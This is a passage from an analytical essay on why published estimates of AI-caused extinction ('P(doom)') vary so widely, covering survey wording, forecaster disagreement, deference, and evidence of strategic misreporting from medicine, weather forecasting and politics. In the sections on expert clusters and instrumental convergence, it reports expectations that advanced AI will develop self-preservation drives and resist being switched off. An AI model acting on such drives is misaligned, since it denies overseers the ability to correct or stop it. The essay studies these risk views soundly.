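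Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because loss of control is one of the ways those advances could cause extinction. Yet the median probability for loss of control was twice as high. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. But the medians exaggerate the difference, because people mostly answer in round numbers. The median is 5% when 47% of respondents answer 10% or more, and 10% when 51% do. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of 4 percentage points between those shares about one time in eleven.

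The effect of the answer format is clearer. In the question about high-level machine intelligence, people had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and they gave the worst one 9% on average. The average for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances was 16.2%. People answering that question weren't told to assume that the machines would exist, so one would expect a lower average. Having to leave room for four other outcomes probably lowered the first average. Differences in temperament can't explain the gap, because everyone who answered the second question had also answered the first.

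Forecasts of when AI will arrive, which affect any P(doom) with a deadline, depend even more on the wording. Respondents who named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The combined forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every *task*, but 2116 for machines that could do every *occupation*.

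AI Impacts, which runs the survey, concedes in its *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters when they had the chance. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the FAQ still describes the new results as "coming soon", even though it dates from after the 2023 paper's journal publication in October 2025.

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, so worried people may have been overrepresented. But the invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as the whole sample. This is good evidence that enthusiasts didn't produce the overall figure. It also means that many respondents arrived at 5% without having thought much about the subject, so what they meant by it may be unclear.

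### One chance in 30 million

Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may still type "5", because a request for a percentage brings to mind whole numbers from 0 to 100. The Forecasting Research Institute found an example of this when it surveyed 912 college graduates, most of them from Britain and the United States. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI.

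In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of known chances, including 1 in 2 for a coin toss, 1 in 300,000 for dying by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time the medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

In the percentage format, the median graduate put the chance of extinction by AI at 6,000 times the chance of dying by lightning. In the other format, the AI estimate was 600,000 times lower, which made extinction 100 times less likely than dying by lightning. Perhaps the graduates had no number in mind beforehand, only a sense that extinction was improbable, and the format influenced how they expressed it.

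The follow-up introduced a new format and a list of very rare events at the same time. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed a way to separate their effects. One group would see the rare events as percentages, and another would see common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five.

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents meant something tiny when they said 5%. A researcher whose guess was 0.0001% would presumably enter 0% or 1%. Many others gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they all meant tiny numbers too. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher probabilities, but if the question format had inflated the answers, theirs would probably have been lower.

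The point about entering 0% or 1% holds only if people begin with a tiny number and round it, which the graduates probably didn't do. The point about reflection is stronger, although some people think a lot about AI risk because it already worries them. An employee of the institute expected the format to have less effect on experts, who mostly had settled views, and on people with practice in forecasting. That is plausible, but no published experiment appears to have tested the 1-in-X format on AI researchers.

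### Four months of argument

The institute surveyed the graduates alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Williams, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. *Superforecasters* are people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Both groups answered identical questions with precise definitions, so wording can't explain why they disagreed. Hadshar gives these medians for AI risk by 2100:

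| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes more than 10% of humans to die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' probability of catastrophe was about six times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction was about eight times as high. But a superforecaster who gave the probability of catastrophe (2.13%) and an expert who gave the probability of extinction (3%) would have seemed almost to agree if neither had defined their terms.

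The tournament offered money for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. Yet *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people it chose because they disagreed. After several weeks of discussion, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptical group's was 0.12%.

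The tournament's format may have made persuasion harder. Participants who commented on the announcement complained of slow written exchanges with strangers, and one reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts also had more ties to the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger. About 42% of them had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

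The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Cautious people who raise every number would produce this pattern, and so would people who sincerely believe that governments handle all kinds of danger badly.

Although the superforecasters reported low probabilities of AI catastrophe, they gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. They treated AI as a priority without reporting a high P(doom), unlike Ben, who said 10% while believing 4%.

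### Fast progress and slow progress

Forecasters who agree on how dangerous powerful AI would be can still disagree on when it will arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The table covers only those who answered this later survey, so its first row differs from the medians above.

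| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, assuming general AI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, assuming general AI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

When both groups assume the same technology and a longer period for things to go wrong, their disagreement shrinks a great deal as a ratio but grows in percentage points, from about 2 to 4 or 5. Part of the increase may reflect other dangers, because the later survey asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it. Only about 20 experts answered. When asked to assume a sudden rise of more than 15% in the world's economic output instead of general AI, the experts gave a figure of 3% for 2100 rather than 6%.

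More recent forecasts also vary with the assumed speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of its expert panel conducted from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The experts gave forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 2% chance in the slow scenario, and a 10% chance in the rapid one, that by 2100 AI will cause more than 10% of humanity to die within a five-year period.

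Suppose two experts accept both of those numbers, but one thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance and the other thinks it has a 90% chance. Ignoring speeds in between, their overall probabilities are

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8% and 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%.

One will sound three times as alarmed as the other, although they agree completely about how dangerous each kind of future would be.

Neither number is a probability of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts rated catastrophe four times as likely as extinction. If the same ratio held in 2026, the 10% estimate for rapid progress would correspond to an extinction risk of about 2.5%.

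The panel also estimated the probability of a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70%, the experts' 62% and the public's 35%. Superforecasters evidently don't give low probabilities to every AI disaster, so their low estimates for extinction probably reflect a belief about extinction in particular.

### Asking people who are already worried

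The highest medians come from people who chose to attend events about the danger. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question covered "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" and did not mention AI, so nuclear war counted too.

Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not have counted a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. For several reasons, then, the 25% is not the group's probability that AI kills everyone.

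Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, adapted the 2023 survey's question for a lecture audience at Harvard. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the lecture. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out one of the main ways a catastrophe might not happen. They chose one of seven ranges instead of typing a number. Only one range was below 5%, and the middle one, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip".

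Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the lecture, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose only from about 51% to 57%, and most people didn't change their answer. As with the researchers' medians of 5% and 10%, a modest shift was enough to move the median to the next step. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt social pressure to give a higher answer after the talk, although the poll was anonymous.

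The audience's starting median was ten times the AI researchers' 5%. But the audience had chosen to attend a lecture about extinction, answered more than two years after the researchers, assumed that nobody would restrain the companies, and picked from a list of ranges. Kestin and Soares changed all of these at once, so their results can't show how much each one contributed to the difference.

### Concern is not a probability

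Some surveys ask how worried people are, which mixes credence with stakes. In 2023, researchers rated how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that respondents might have been concerned about a scenario because they thought it especially disastrous, especially likely or both, and that the data can't separate these reasons.

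The same problem affects the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could agree with it as readily as someone who puts it at 50%. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% agreed, as did 93% of the Harvard audience before the lecture.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated", so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a person can think that a 10% estimate is exaggerated but that a 1% chance is still alarming.

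Field found that the experts' opinions formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool that humans could switch off. Those in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. These different beliefs about how AI will behave could lead two people to give very different probabilities, even if they were equally cautious and neither wanted to influence the listener.

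The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence*, or knew only the name. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that explaining such concepts would make communication about safety more effective. But people may also avoid the literature because they already find the danger implausible. The link between knowledge and concern is also hard to interpret because only 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample had come through an AI safety fellowship.

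### Other people's numbers

A P(doom) also depends on how much weight the speaker gives to other people's opinions. A forecaster's *inside view* is the probability she reaches through her own reasoning. Her *all-things-considered view* also takes into account that other well-informed people disagree with her. One forecaster's P(doom) was 42% on the inside view and 17% all things considered. The same distinction may explain Hinton's two figures, above 50% and 10% to 20%.

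The gap between 42% and 17% implies a lot of deference. Suppose someone with an inside view of 42% averages it with the AI researchers' median of 5%, and let w be the weight on her own view. Then

42w + 5(1 − w) = 17,

which gives w = 0.32. She trusts her own reasoning only half as much as the consensus.

If everyone deferred like this, reported probabilities would differ much less than inside views. A sceptic with an inside view of 1% and the same w would report 3.7%, so inside views that differ by a factor of 42 would lead to reports that differ by a factor of less than 5. The 2023 survey asked "What probability do you put on" the outcome, without specifying whether respondents should give their inside view or the one they reached after deferring to others. Two people with the same inside view of 42% could therefore have answered 42% and 17%.

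Deference works badly if people are wrong about what others think. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Anyone who adjusted their own forecast towards those overestimates would have ended up with a higher number than if they had known the actual forecasts.

Language models are an extreme example of repeated opinion. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's general question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, that range was 0% to 70%.

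The models were trained on overlapping collections of human writing, which probably included published estimates of P(doom), and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Kauk therefore thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. If five chatbots each answer "about 10%", those answers probably reflect a single opinion.

Repetition doesn't explain everything Kauk found. The expected answer rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. The more capable models' estimates might be better justified, or developers might have trained those models differently. Kauk suggests testing whether the answers persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

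### How much of the disagreement is left

Wording explains very little of the variation in answers among researchers who all typed percentages. Their answers to the general question had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If half of them had answered one wording and half another, and the two averages had differed by 10 points (more than the gap between 9% and 16.2%), the wording would have accounted for only about 5% of the variance in their answers.

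Wording matters much more for P(doom) figures that people volunteer in interviews, because each speaker chooses the event and the conditions. In the surveys, the probability was about five times higher for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity than for extinction, and about five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. The forecaster who gave both an inside view and an all-things-considered view put the probability 2.5 times higher in the inside view. If all three differences pointed the same way, two people with the same beliefs could give numbers about 60 times apart.

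Together, the three differences would multiply an estimate by about 60. That is enough to turn 0.4% into about 25%, but it would raise LeCun's 0.01% only to 0.6%, and Yudkowsky's figure is above 95%. Getting from LeCun's figure to Yudkowsky's takes about 13 doublings, and the three differences would account for about 6 of them. This assumes that both men mean the long run. An unstated deadline could matter more than the three differences combined, since the tournament's AI experts put extinction at 0.02% by 2030 and 3% by 2100, a factor of 150.

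The 1-in-X format could also undermine this calculation. If AI researchers responded to it as the graduates did, it would shift their answers by more than the gap between LeCun's and Yudkowsky's estimates, and we would have reason to doubt that most of them had a definite credence to report.

People still disagree widely when the event, deadline and format are the same. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of forecasts for extinction by AI before 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. That range excludes seven people who answered exactly zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* suggests they probably meant "astronomically low".

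## Strategic probability reports in other fields

Dev, the invented researcher, believed 2% but knowingly said 10% to influence legislators. Nobody can detect a real researcher doing this by waiting to see whether AI causes extinction. In other fields, researchers have compared people's reports with what they say in private, what later happened, or what they say when paid for correct answers. Economists have also worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker whose aims she knows.

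### A listener who knows the slant

Suppose a geologist estimates the chance of a serious landslide above a town this year, and the mayor decides how much of an emergency fund to spend on protection. The mayor wants to spend 1% of the fund for each percentage point of risk. The geologist is more anxious and wants her to spend 10 points more than that. If she took his estimates at face value, he would add 10 points to each one. She knows this, so she subtracts 10, and he responds by adding 20. He can offset any other amount she subtracts in the same way.

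Economists call this situation *cheap talk*, because the geologist faces no penalty for what he says and the mayor can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that a speaker in this situation in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. If the mayor initially considers every risk from 0% to 100% equally likely, the geologist can convey at most two ranges, saying "low" when the risk is below 30% and "high" when it is above. She then spends the percentage of the fund that matches the middle of the reported range, which is 15% for "low" and 65% for "high".

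He has no reason to lie about which range the risk is in. When the risk is exactly 30%, he wants her to spend 40%, and 15% and 65% are equally far from that. He prefers the result of saying "low" when the risk is below 30% and "high" when it is above. But the mayor can't find out whether "low" means 2% or 28%, because if she responded to finer distinctions, he would start to exaggerate the risk.

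The number of ranges depends on how far apart their aims are. If b is the extra spending he wants, as a fraction of the fund, he can convey N ranges only if

2 × N × (N − 1) × b < 1.

A slant of 1 point allows seven ranges, and a slant of 5 points allows three. At 25 points or more there is only one, so the mayor learns nothing. Wolitzky (2024) adds in *Lecture 4* that talk can fail even when the two sides' aims are close. If the mayor ignores the geologist, the geologist has no reason to choose his words carefully, and if he doesn't, she is right to ignore him. When a speaker wants the same action whatever the truth is, this is the only possible result. Dev's 10% therefore works only on legislators who don't know that he is such a speaker.

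Most people dislike lying, or at least fear being caught. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this by penalizing speakers more for larger lies. Nearly everyone in the model still exaggerates, but a listener who understands the incentives can infer what the speaker believes from most claims, except the highest ones, where speakers with different beliefs say the same thing. The mayor might hear 35% and correctly take it to mean 20%, while a resident who read the 35% in the newspaper would probably believe it.

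### Forecasting for reputation or a prize

Forecasters can have reasons to misreport even if they don't care what anyone does with the forecast. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006), by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, shows how forecasters who want to look well informed may shift their forecasts towards the consensus. For example, an economist's colleagues might all expect growth of 2%, while her own research points to 4%. She trusts the two equally, so her honest forecast is 3%. Her clients know her method, and if she says 3% they will infer that her research pointed to 4%. But she expects growth of 3%, so she expects to look most skilful afterwards if they think her research pointed to 3%. She therefore says 2.5%, which would lead them to think so. Once her clients expect this, they will correct for it, and like the geologist, she will be able to convey only roughly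 what she found.

A prize for the best forecast has the opposite effect. Twenty forecasters who correctly predict 3% growth share the credit, whereas someone who alone correctly predicts 5% gets all of it. David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum used this idea in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999) to explain why forecasters with identical information might disagree. In twenty years of American growth forecasts, they found that forecasters in industries where publicity mattered most strayed furthest from the consensus, as their theory predicted. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual, so straying from it usually made forecasts less accurate.

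Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a forecaster who is far ahead should report more cautious probabilities than she believes. Suppose that 32 events each have a chance of either 10% or 90%. One contestant knows which is which, and her rivals know nothing and say 50% every time. The lowest total of squared errors wins. If she reports the true chances, she loses when the less likely outcome occurs in 10 or more events. If she reports 30% and 70% instead, she loses only when it occurs in 13 or more. She expects about three such surprises, so the milder reports worsen her average score, but they make her less likely to lose.

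Monroe and colleagues prove that honesty may not be the best policy in a forecasting contest, however many questions it has, although many people had assumed that enough questions would make it so. They also prove that two contestants will report roughly what they believe if each has a chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts. In a contest with one question, a contestant who knows nothing and so believes 50% does best to report 0% or 100%.

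Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found such incentives on real websites. Good Judgment Open's scoring formula sometimes gave forecasters a better expected score for reporting a probability much higher than their own. Metaculus tournaments paid only the top few places, which rewarded forecasters for distorting their probabilities and withholding useful information. Sempere and Lawsen also mention a motive closer to Dev's. A forecast about Ebola can change how governments respond, so the forecast that saves the most lives may not be the most accurate.

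### What doctors expect and what they would say

These models show that people can gain by misreporting, but not how often they do it. The most direct evidence comes from *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life* (Lamont and Christakis, 2001), which compared doctors' own estimates of survival with the estimates they would give patients. It covered 326 patients whose doctors had referred them to five hospices in Chicago. In a telephone survey, each doctor gave a best estimate of how long the patient had to live. Twenty questions and about two minutes later, the doctor said what they would tell the patient or family if they insisted on an estimate. *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer* calls making the estimate "foreseeing" and communicating it "foretelling".

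The doctors gave a private estimate for 300 of the patients.

| What the doctor would tell the patient | Share of patients | Median change from the private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The same estimate | 37% | None |
| A longer survival time | 28% | 31 days longer |
| A shorter survival time | 12% | 19 days shorter |
| No estimate | 23% | Not applicable |

Some doctors may have forgotten their first answer. But random slips should produce about as many shorter times as longer ones, and there were 85 longer and 36 shorter. Even if all 36 shorter times were slips, and 36 of the longer ones were too, that would leave about 49 patients whose doctors deliberately added time. The survey can't show what the doctors said to patients in person, where they might have been franker or less frank.

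The doctors' private estimates were further from actual survival than from their stated estimates. The median private estimate was 75 days, the median estimate meant for patients was 90, and the median patient lived for 26. A family that learned the doctor's sincere opinion would still have expected far too much time.

Some of the shorter estimates may also have been the more considered ones. Doctors who had recently sent several patients to hospices were especially likely to give patients a shorter estimate than they gave researchers. Lamont and Christakis suggest that experienced doctors may know their first guesses run long and try to correct for it. In that case, although a private answer is good evidence of belief, the estimate given to the patient would be closer to the doctor's all-things-considered belief than the one given to researchers.

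### Rain that didn't come

Weather forecasters make enough predictions for researchers to check their probabilities against outcomes. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected 169,163 of the American television channel's online forecasts for 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Its short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% roughly matched how often it rained.

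The usual explanation for overstating the chance of rain is that viewers forgive a forecaster for an unexpectedly dry day but not for unexpected rain. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, told the statistician Nate Silver that if its rain forecasts had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble" (in an article reproduced in Curry (2012), *The weatherman is not a moron*). ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019) also describes the "wet bias" as deliberate exaggeration. If it was deliberate, the channel knowingly did what people in the poisoned-apple experiments may have done without noticing.

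Bickel and Kim, who had worked with Rose to understand the channel's methods, suggested that the high forecasts came from the way the channel produced its numbers. Forecasters changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probability itself, and a computer adjusted the number to match. The software counted any chance of precipitation up to 29% as dry, and it seems to have treated all the dry probabilities as nearly the same. A low number could therefore be wrong without anyone choosing to exaggerate. The outcomes show that the forecasts were too high, but not whether the people who issued them believed them.

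The channel's treatment of 50% is clearer evidence of intent. Among 16,815 forecasts made eight days ahead, Bickel and Kim counted 4,082 that gave a 60% chance of rain and only 95 that gave 50%. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) explains that the channel avoided 50% on purpose because it thought viewers would take the number to mean that the forecasters had no idea. It rained on only about a fifth of the days, so 50% would in fact have been a strong warning.

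The wet bias had mostly disappeared by the time Silver made it famous. Bickel and colleagues checked almost 13 million forecasts from November 2008 to October 2010. The Weather Channel gave a 20.8% chance of rain on average, and it rained slightly more often than that. Forecasts from the government's National Weather Service were too low. In the warmer months, its forecasts three days ahead averaged 15.8%, but it rained 21.9% of the time. Part of that gap arose because the service usually left out chances below 20% and the researchers counted a missing number as zero.

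By comparing enough past forecasts with outcomes, a regular viewer can learn to read the channel's "20%" as about 5% without knowing why the forecasts are biased. Some researchers have tried a similar check on climate science, which offers far fewer outcomes to compare.

### Scientists who avoid drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to understate future climate change, although sceptics often accuse them of exaggerating it to win attention and funding. They reviewed studies that compared later measurements with the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2001 the panel projected that sea levels would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but they rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than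 the models had predicted, and the panel's projections had left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release.

The evidence is mixed. The panel's first report, in 1990, overestimated both warming and sea-level rise, while its later temperature projections were roughly right. Several of the studies used the same measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But none of them found a general tendency to exaggerate.

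Brysse and colleagues call the tendency "erring on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint so highly that they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, and may also fear being called alarmist. The climatologist Stephen Schneider described the opposite pressure. He wrote that scientists who want to prevent a disaster need publicity, which tempts them to "offer up scary scenarios" and leave out their doubts. He said each scientist had to balance being effective with being honest, and hoped "that means being both".

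None of this shows that climate scientists privately expected worse than they published. Lamont and Christakis asked doctors for both their private and their reported estimates, but nobody asked the climate scientists for both. The climate models may have missed ways in which ice sheets break up, in which case the projections were low because the scientists' own expectations were low. The demand for extra evidence could also keep a scientist from believing in rapid ice loss until the evidence is overwhelming, or it could lead one who already believes in it to delay publishing. The sea-level record would look the same in both cases. Brysse and colleagues accept that there are probably several causes, including the difficulty of predicting a system that can change abruptly.

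### Paying partisans to be right

In surveys, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the American budget deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. Both claims are false. Respondents may believe them, or they may be taking the chance to criticise the other party, which political scientists call *cheerleading*.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tested this by paying some randomly chosen respondents for correct answers. Small payments cut the gap between the parties' answers by more than half. In one experiment they also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", and the gap fell by about 80%. Without the second payment, someone who knows nothing about the deficit will guess, and may well guess in her party's favour. If a correct answer earns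 $1 and "don't know" earns 40 cents, a respondent who cares only about the money should guess only when she is more than 40% sure. Apparently, many people who had given a partisan answer were less sure than that.

Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna ran similar experiments the same year, with questions about the economy. They paid one group for accuracy and asked another to answer correctly for the sake of the research. Both groups gave less partisan answers than people who saw the ordinary questions. Since a request was enough to change some answers, many respondents had probably treated a question of fact as a request for their opinion of the government, and hadn't thought of themselves as lying.

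The payments may not reveal beliefs that respondents already held. Someone who stands to earn a dollar may think harder and form a new belief. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a 2019 review by John Bullock and Gabriel Lenz, stresses the difference between beliefs that people already hold and answers that they construct on the spot. Respondents may also guess which answer the researchers consider correct. A Republican who distrusts official statistics could give the official deficit figure to earn the dollar while still believing that the deficit rose, in which case the unpaid answer would have been the sincere one.

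The opposite error is also possible, because a loyal supporter may enjoy praising her party more than getting the dollar. Any gap that remains after payment could therefore still include some cheerleading. Larger payments would reduce this problem but worsen the others, because they give people more reason to look up the answer or say what they think the researcher wants.

Later experiments found less cheerleading than the early ones. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) paid people for correct answers and let them look for information before answering. The payments narrowed the gap between the parties only modestly, and people still chose sources that favoured their own side. Respondents who knew the truth and were hiding it should have had little use for friendly sources when money was at stake. Peterson and Iyengar concluded that most of the partisan errors in their study were sincere.

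Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks found a way to detect partisan cheerleading without paying anyone. Shortly after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, they showed Americans two unlabelled photographs, one of the crowd at his ceremony and one of the much larger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which contained more people. About 15% of Trump's voters chose the photograph of his crowd, which had large empty spaces, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3% of people who hadn't voted. Since the answer was visible in the photographs, most of the extra 12 or 13 points were probably not honest mistakes. The method works only when the truth is so plain that researchers can be sure what respondents believe.

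## Whether public P(doom) statements are advocacy

The photograph test that exposed insincere answers from some Trump voters won't work on P(doom), because nobody can yet check whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Observers can only work out what each explanation of the public numbers predicts and compare it with scattered evidence.

The speakers themselves say they are sincere. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that within the AI safety community, a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause, and they note that campaigners use high estimates to justify restrictive laws. Other critics see the warnings as advertising. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) rejects this theory but fairly states its reasoning, which is that AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart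 enough to help your business. Shendruk thinks it "a safe bet" that someone benefits from the hype. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman finds it paradoxical that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a warning about extinction while pursuing the technology so aggressively. Coxon, by contrast, alleges that executives sound calmer in the press than in private.

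| If speakers... | Their private numbers should be | The highest public numbers should come from |
|---|---|---|
| say what they believe | The same | People who think the technology most dangerous, whoever pays them |
| raise the number to win attention, funding or regulation | Lower | Campaigners, and people whose work depends on the danger |
| raise the number to make products look powerful | Lower | People who sell AI or own shares in it |
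| lower the number to seem respectable or protect an employer | Higher | People with no employer or reputation to protect |

One person can do several of these things. A chief executive might raise their stated P(doom) when talking to a senator and lower it when talking to a nervous investor.

### People with no cause to promote

Campaigners don't appear to be responsible for the high numbers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. If they were, leaving them out should lower the numbers, but researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, so few can have been committed campaigners.

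The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, when AI companies had much less to advertise. The publicity of 2023 therefore can't have created that figure, even though the press carried many warnings about AI that year and people who have barely thought about a question may repeat what campaigners say.

The advertising theory also predicts higher numbers from researchers in industry than from academics. AI Impacts reports that both groups had medians of at least 5% in 2023, but doesn't give the exact figures, so there could still be a modest difference. Alexander cites the 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a probability of at least 10%, which suggests that people without a financial stake in an AI company also give such estimates.

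These results come from people who filled in a questionnaire, not from people who announce a P(doom) on television. They show that a public figure who says 10% is well within the normal range of opinion in the field, but not that he believes it. Dev, who believed 2%, might have picked 10% because so many of his colleagues give that answer.

### Giving up the shares

The advertising theory does not fit Daniel Kokotajlo or Coxon well, because someone who exaggerates the danger to raise the value of his shares has no reason to give them up. Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions, according to Alexander.

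But a resignation is better evidence of serious concern than of any particular probability. Coxon might have resigned as readily at a credence of 3% as at 60%, since a 3% chance of killing everyone is reason enough to leave. A person who gives up a fortune for a cause might also be willing to exaggerate for it, so resignations fit Dev's motive quite well, even though they count against greed.

Alexander also points out that some company leaders worried about AI before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he worried about an arms race between developers. Both events predate Claude, which makes his concern look sincere, but they don't show that his current figure of 25% is his credence, or that commercial considerations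 never affect when he mentions it.

Anthropic's stock market offering is harder to interpret. The company's value rose above $2 trillion despite Amodei's warnings about biological weapons and extinction, as Kennedy (2026) recounts in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. Investors may have been impressed by the warnings, or may have ignored them and looked at the revenue. To tell which, we would need to know what the shares would have sold for without the warnings. Kennedy notes that the warnings also help the company because investors who lose money can't complain that they weren't told of the risks.

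Another popular theory is that large AI companies want regulation because it would keep out competitors. A large company could easily afford a safety rule that costs $50 million a year to follow, but the same rule would put a start-up out of business. Amodei's call to slow the most advanced models would restrain Anthropic itself, which seems to count against this theory, although a slowdown could also preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead. Alexander calls all these theories "clearly false". His evidence shows that company leaders didn't invent the worry for commercial reasons, but it doesn't rule out that their companies now find it useful.

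### Unnamed answers

Lamont and Christakis asked doctors both what they expected and what they would tell the patient. No published study appears to have asked AI researchers for both a private and a public P(doom). The nearest substitute is to compare anonymised surveys with estimates that other people gave under their own names.

For *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and published the 44 replies anonymously. The median probability that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been was 20% because humanity did too little technical safety research, and 30% because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. A commenter who had collected about 15 earlier estimates, many of them public, thought these results were roughly the fourth highest, which is what we should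 see if people lower their numbers in public.

Bensinger suggested that scientists may understate a risk because one who calls it improbable but worth worrying about sounds sober, while one who calls it probable sounds like a crank. Another commenter reported unintentionally giving uncharacteristically low probabilities for the arrival of powerful AI in two conversations with people who might find high numbers off-putting, and realising it only afterwards.

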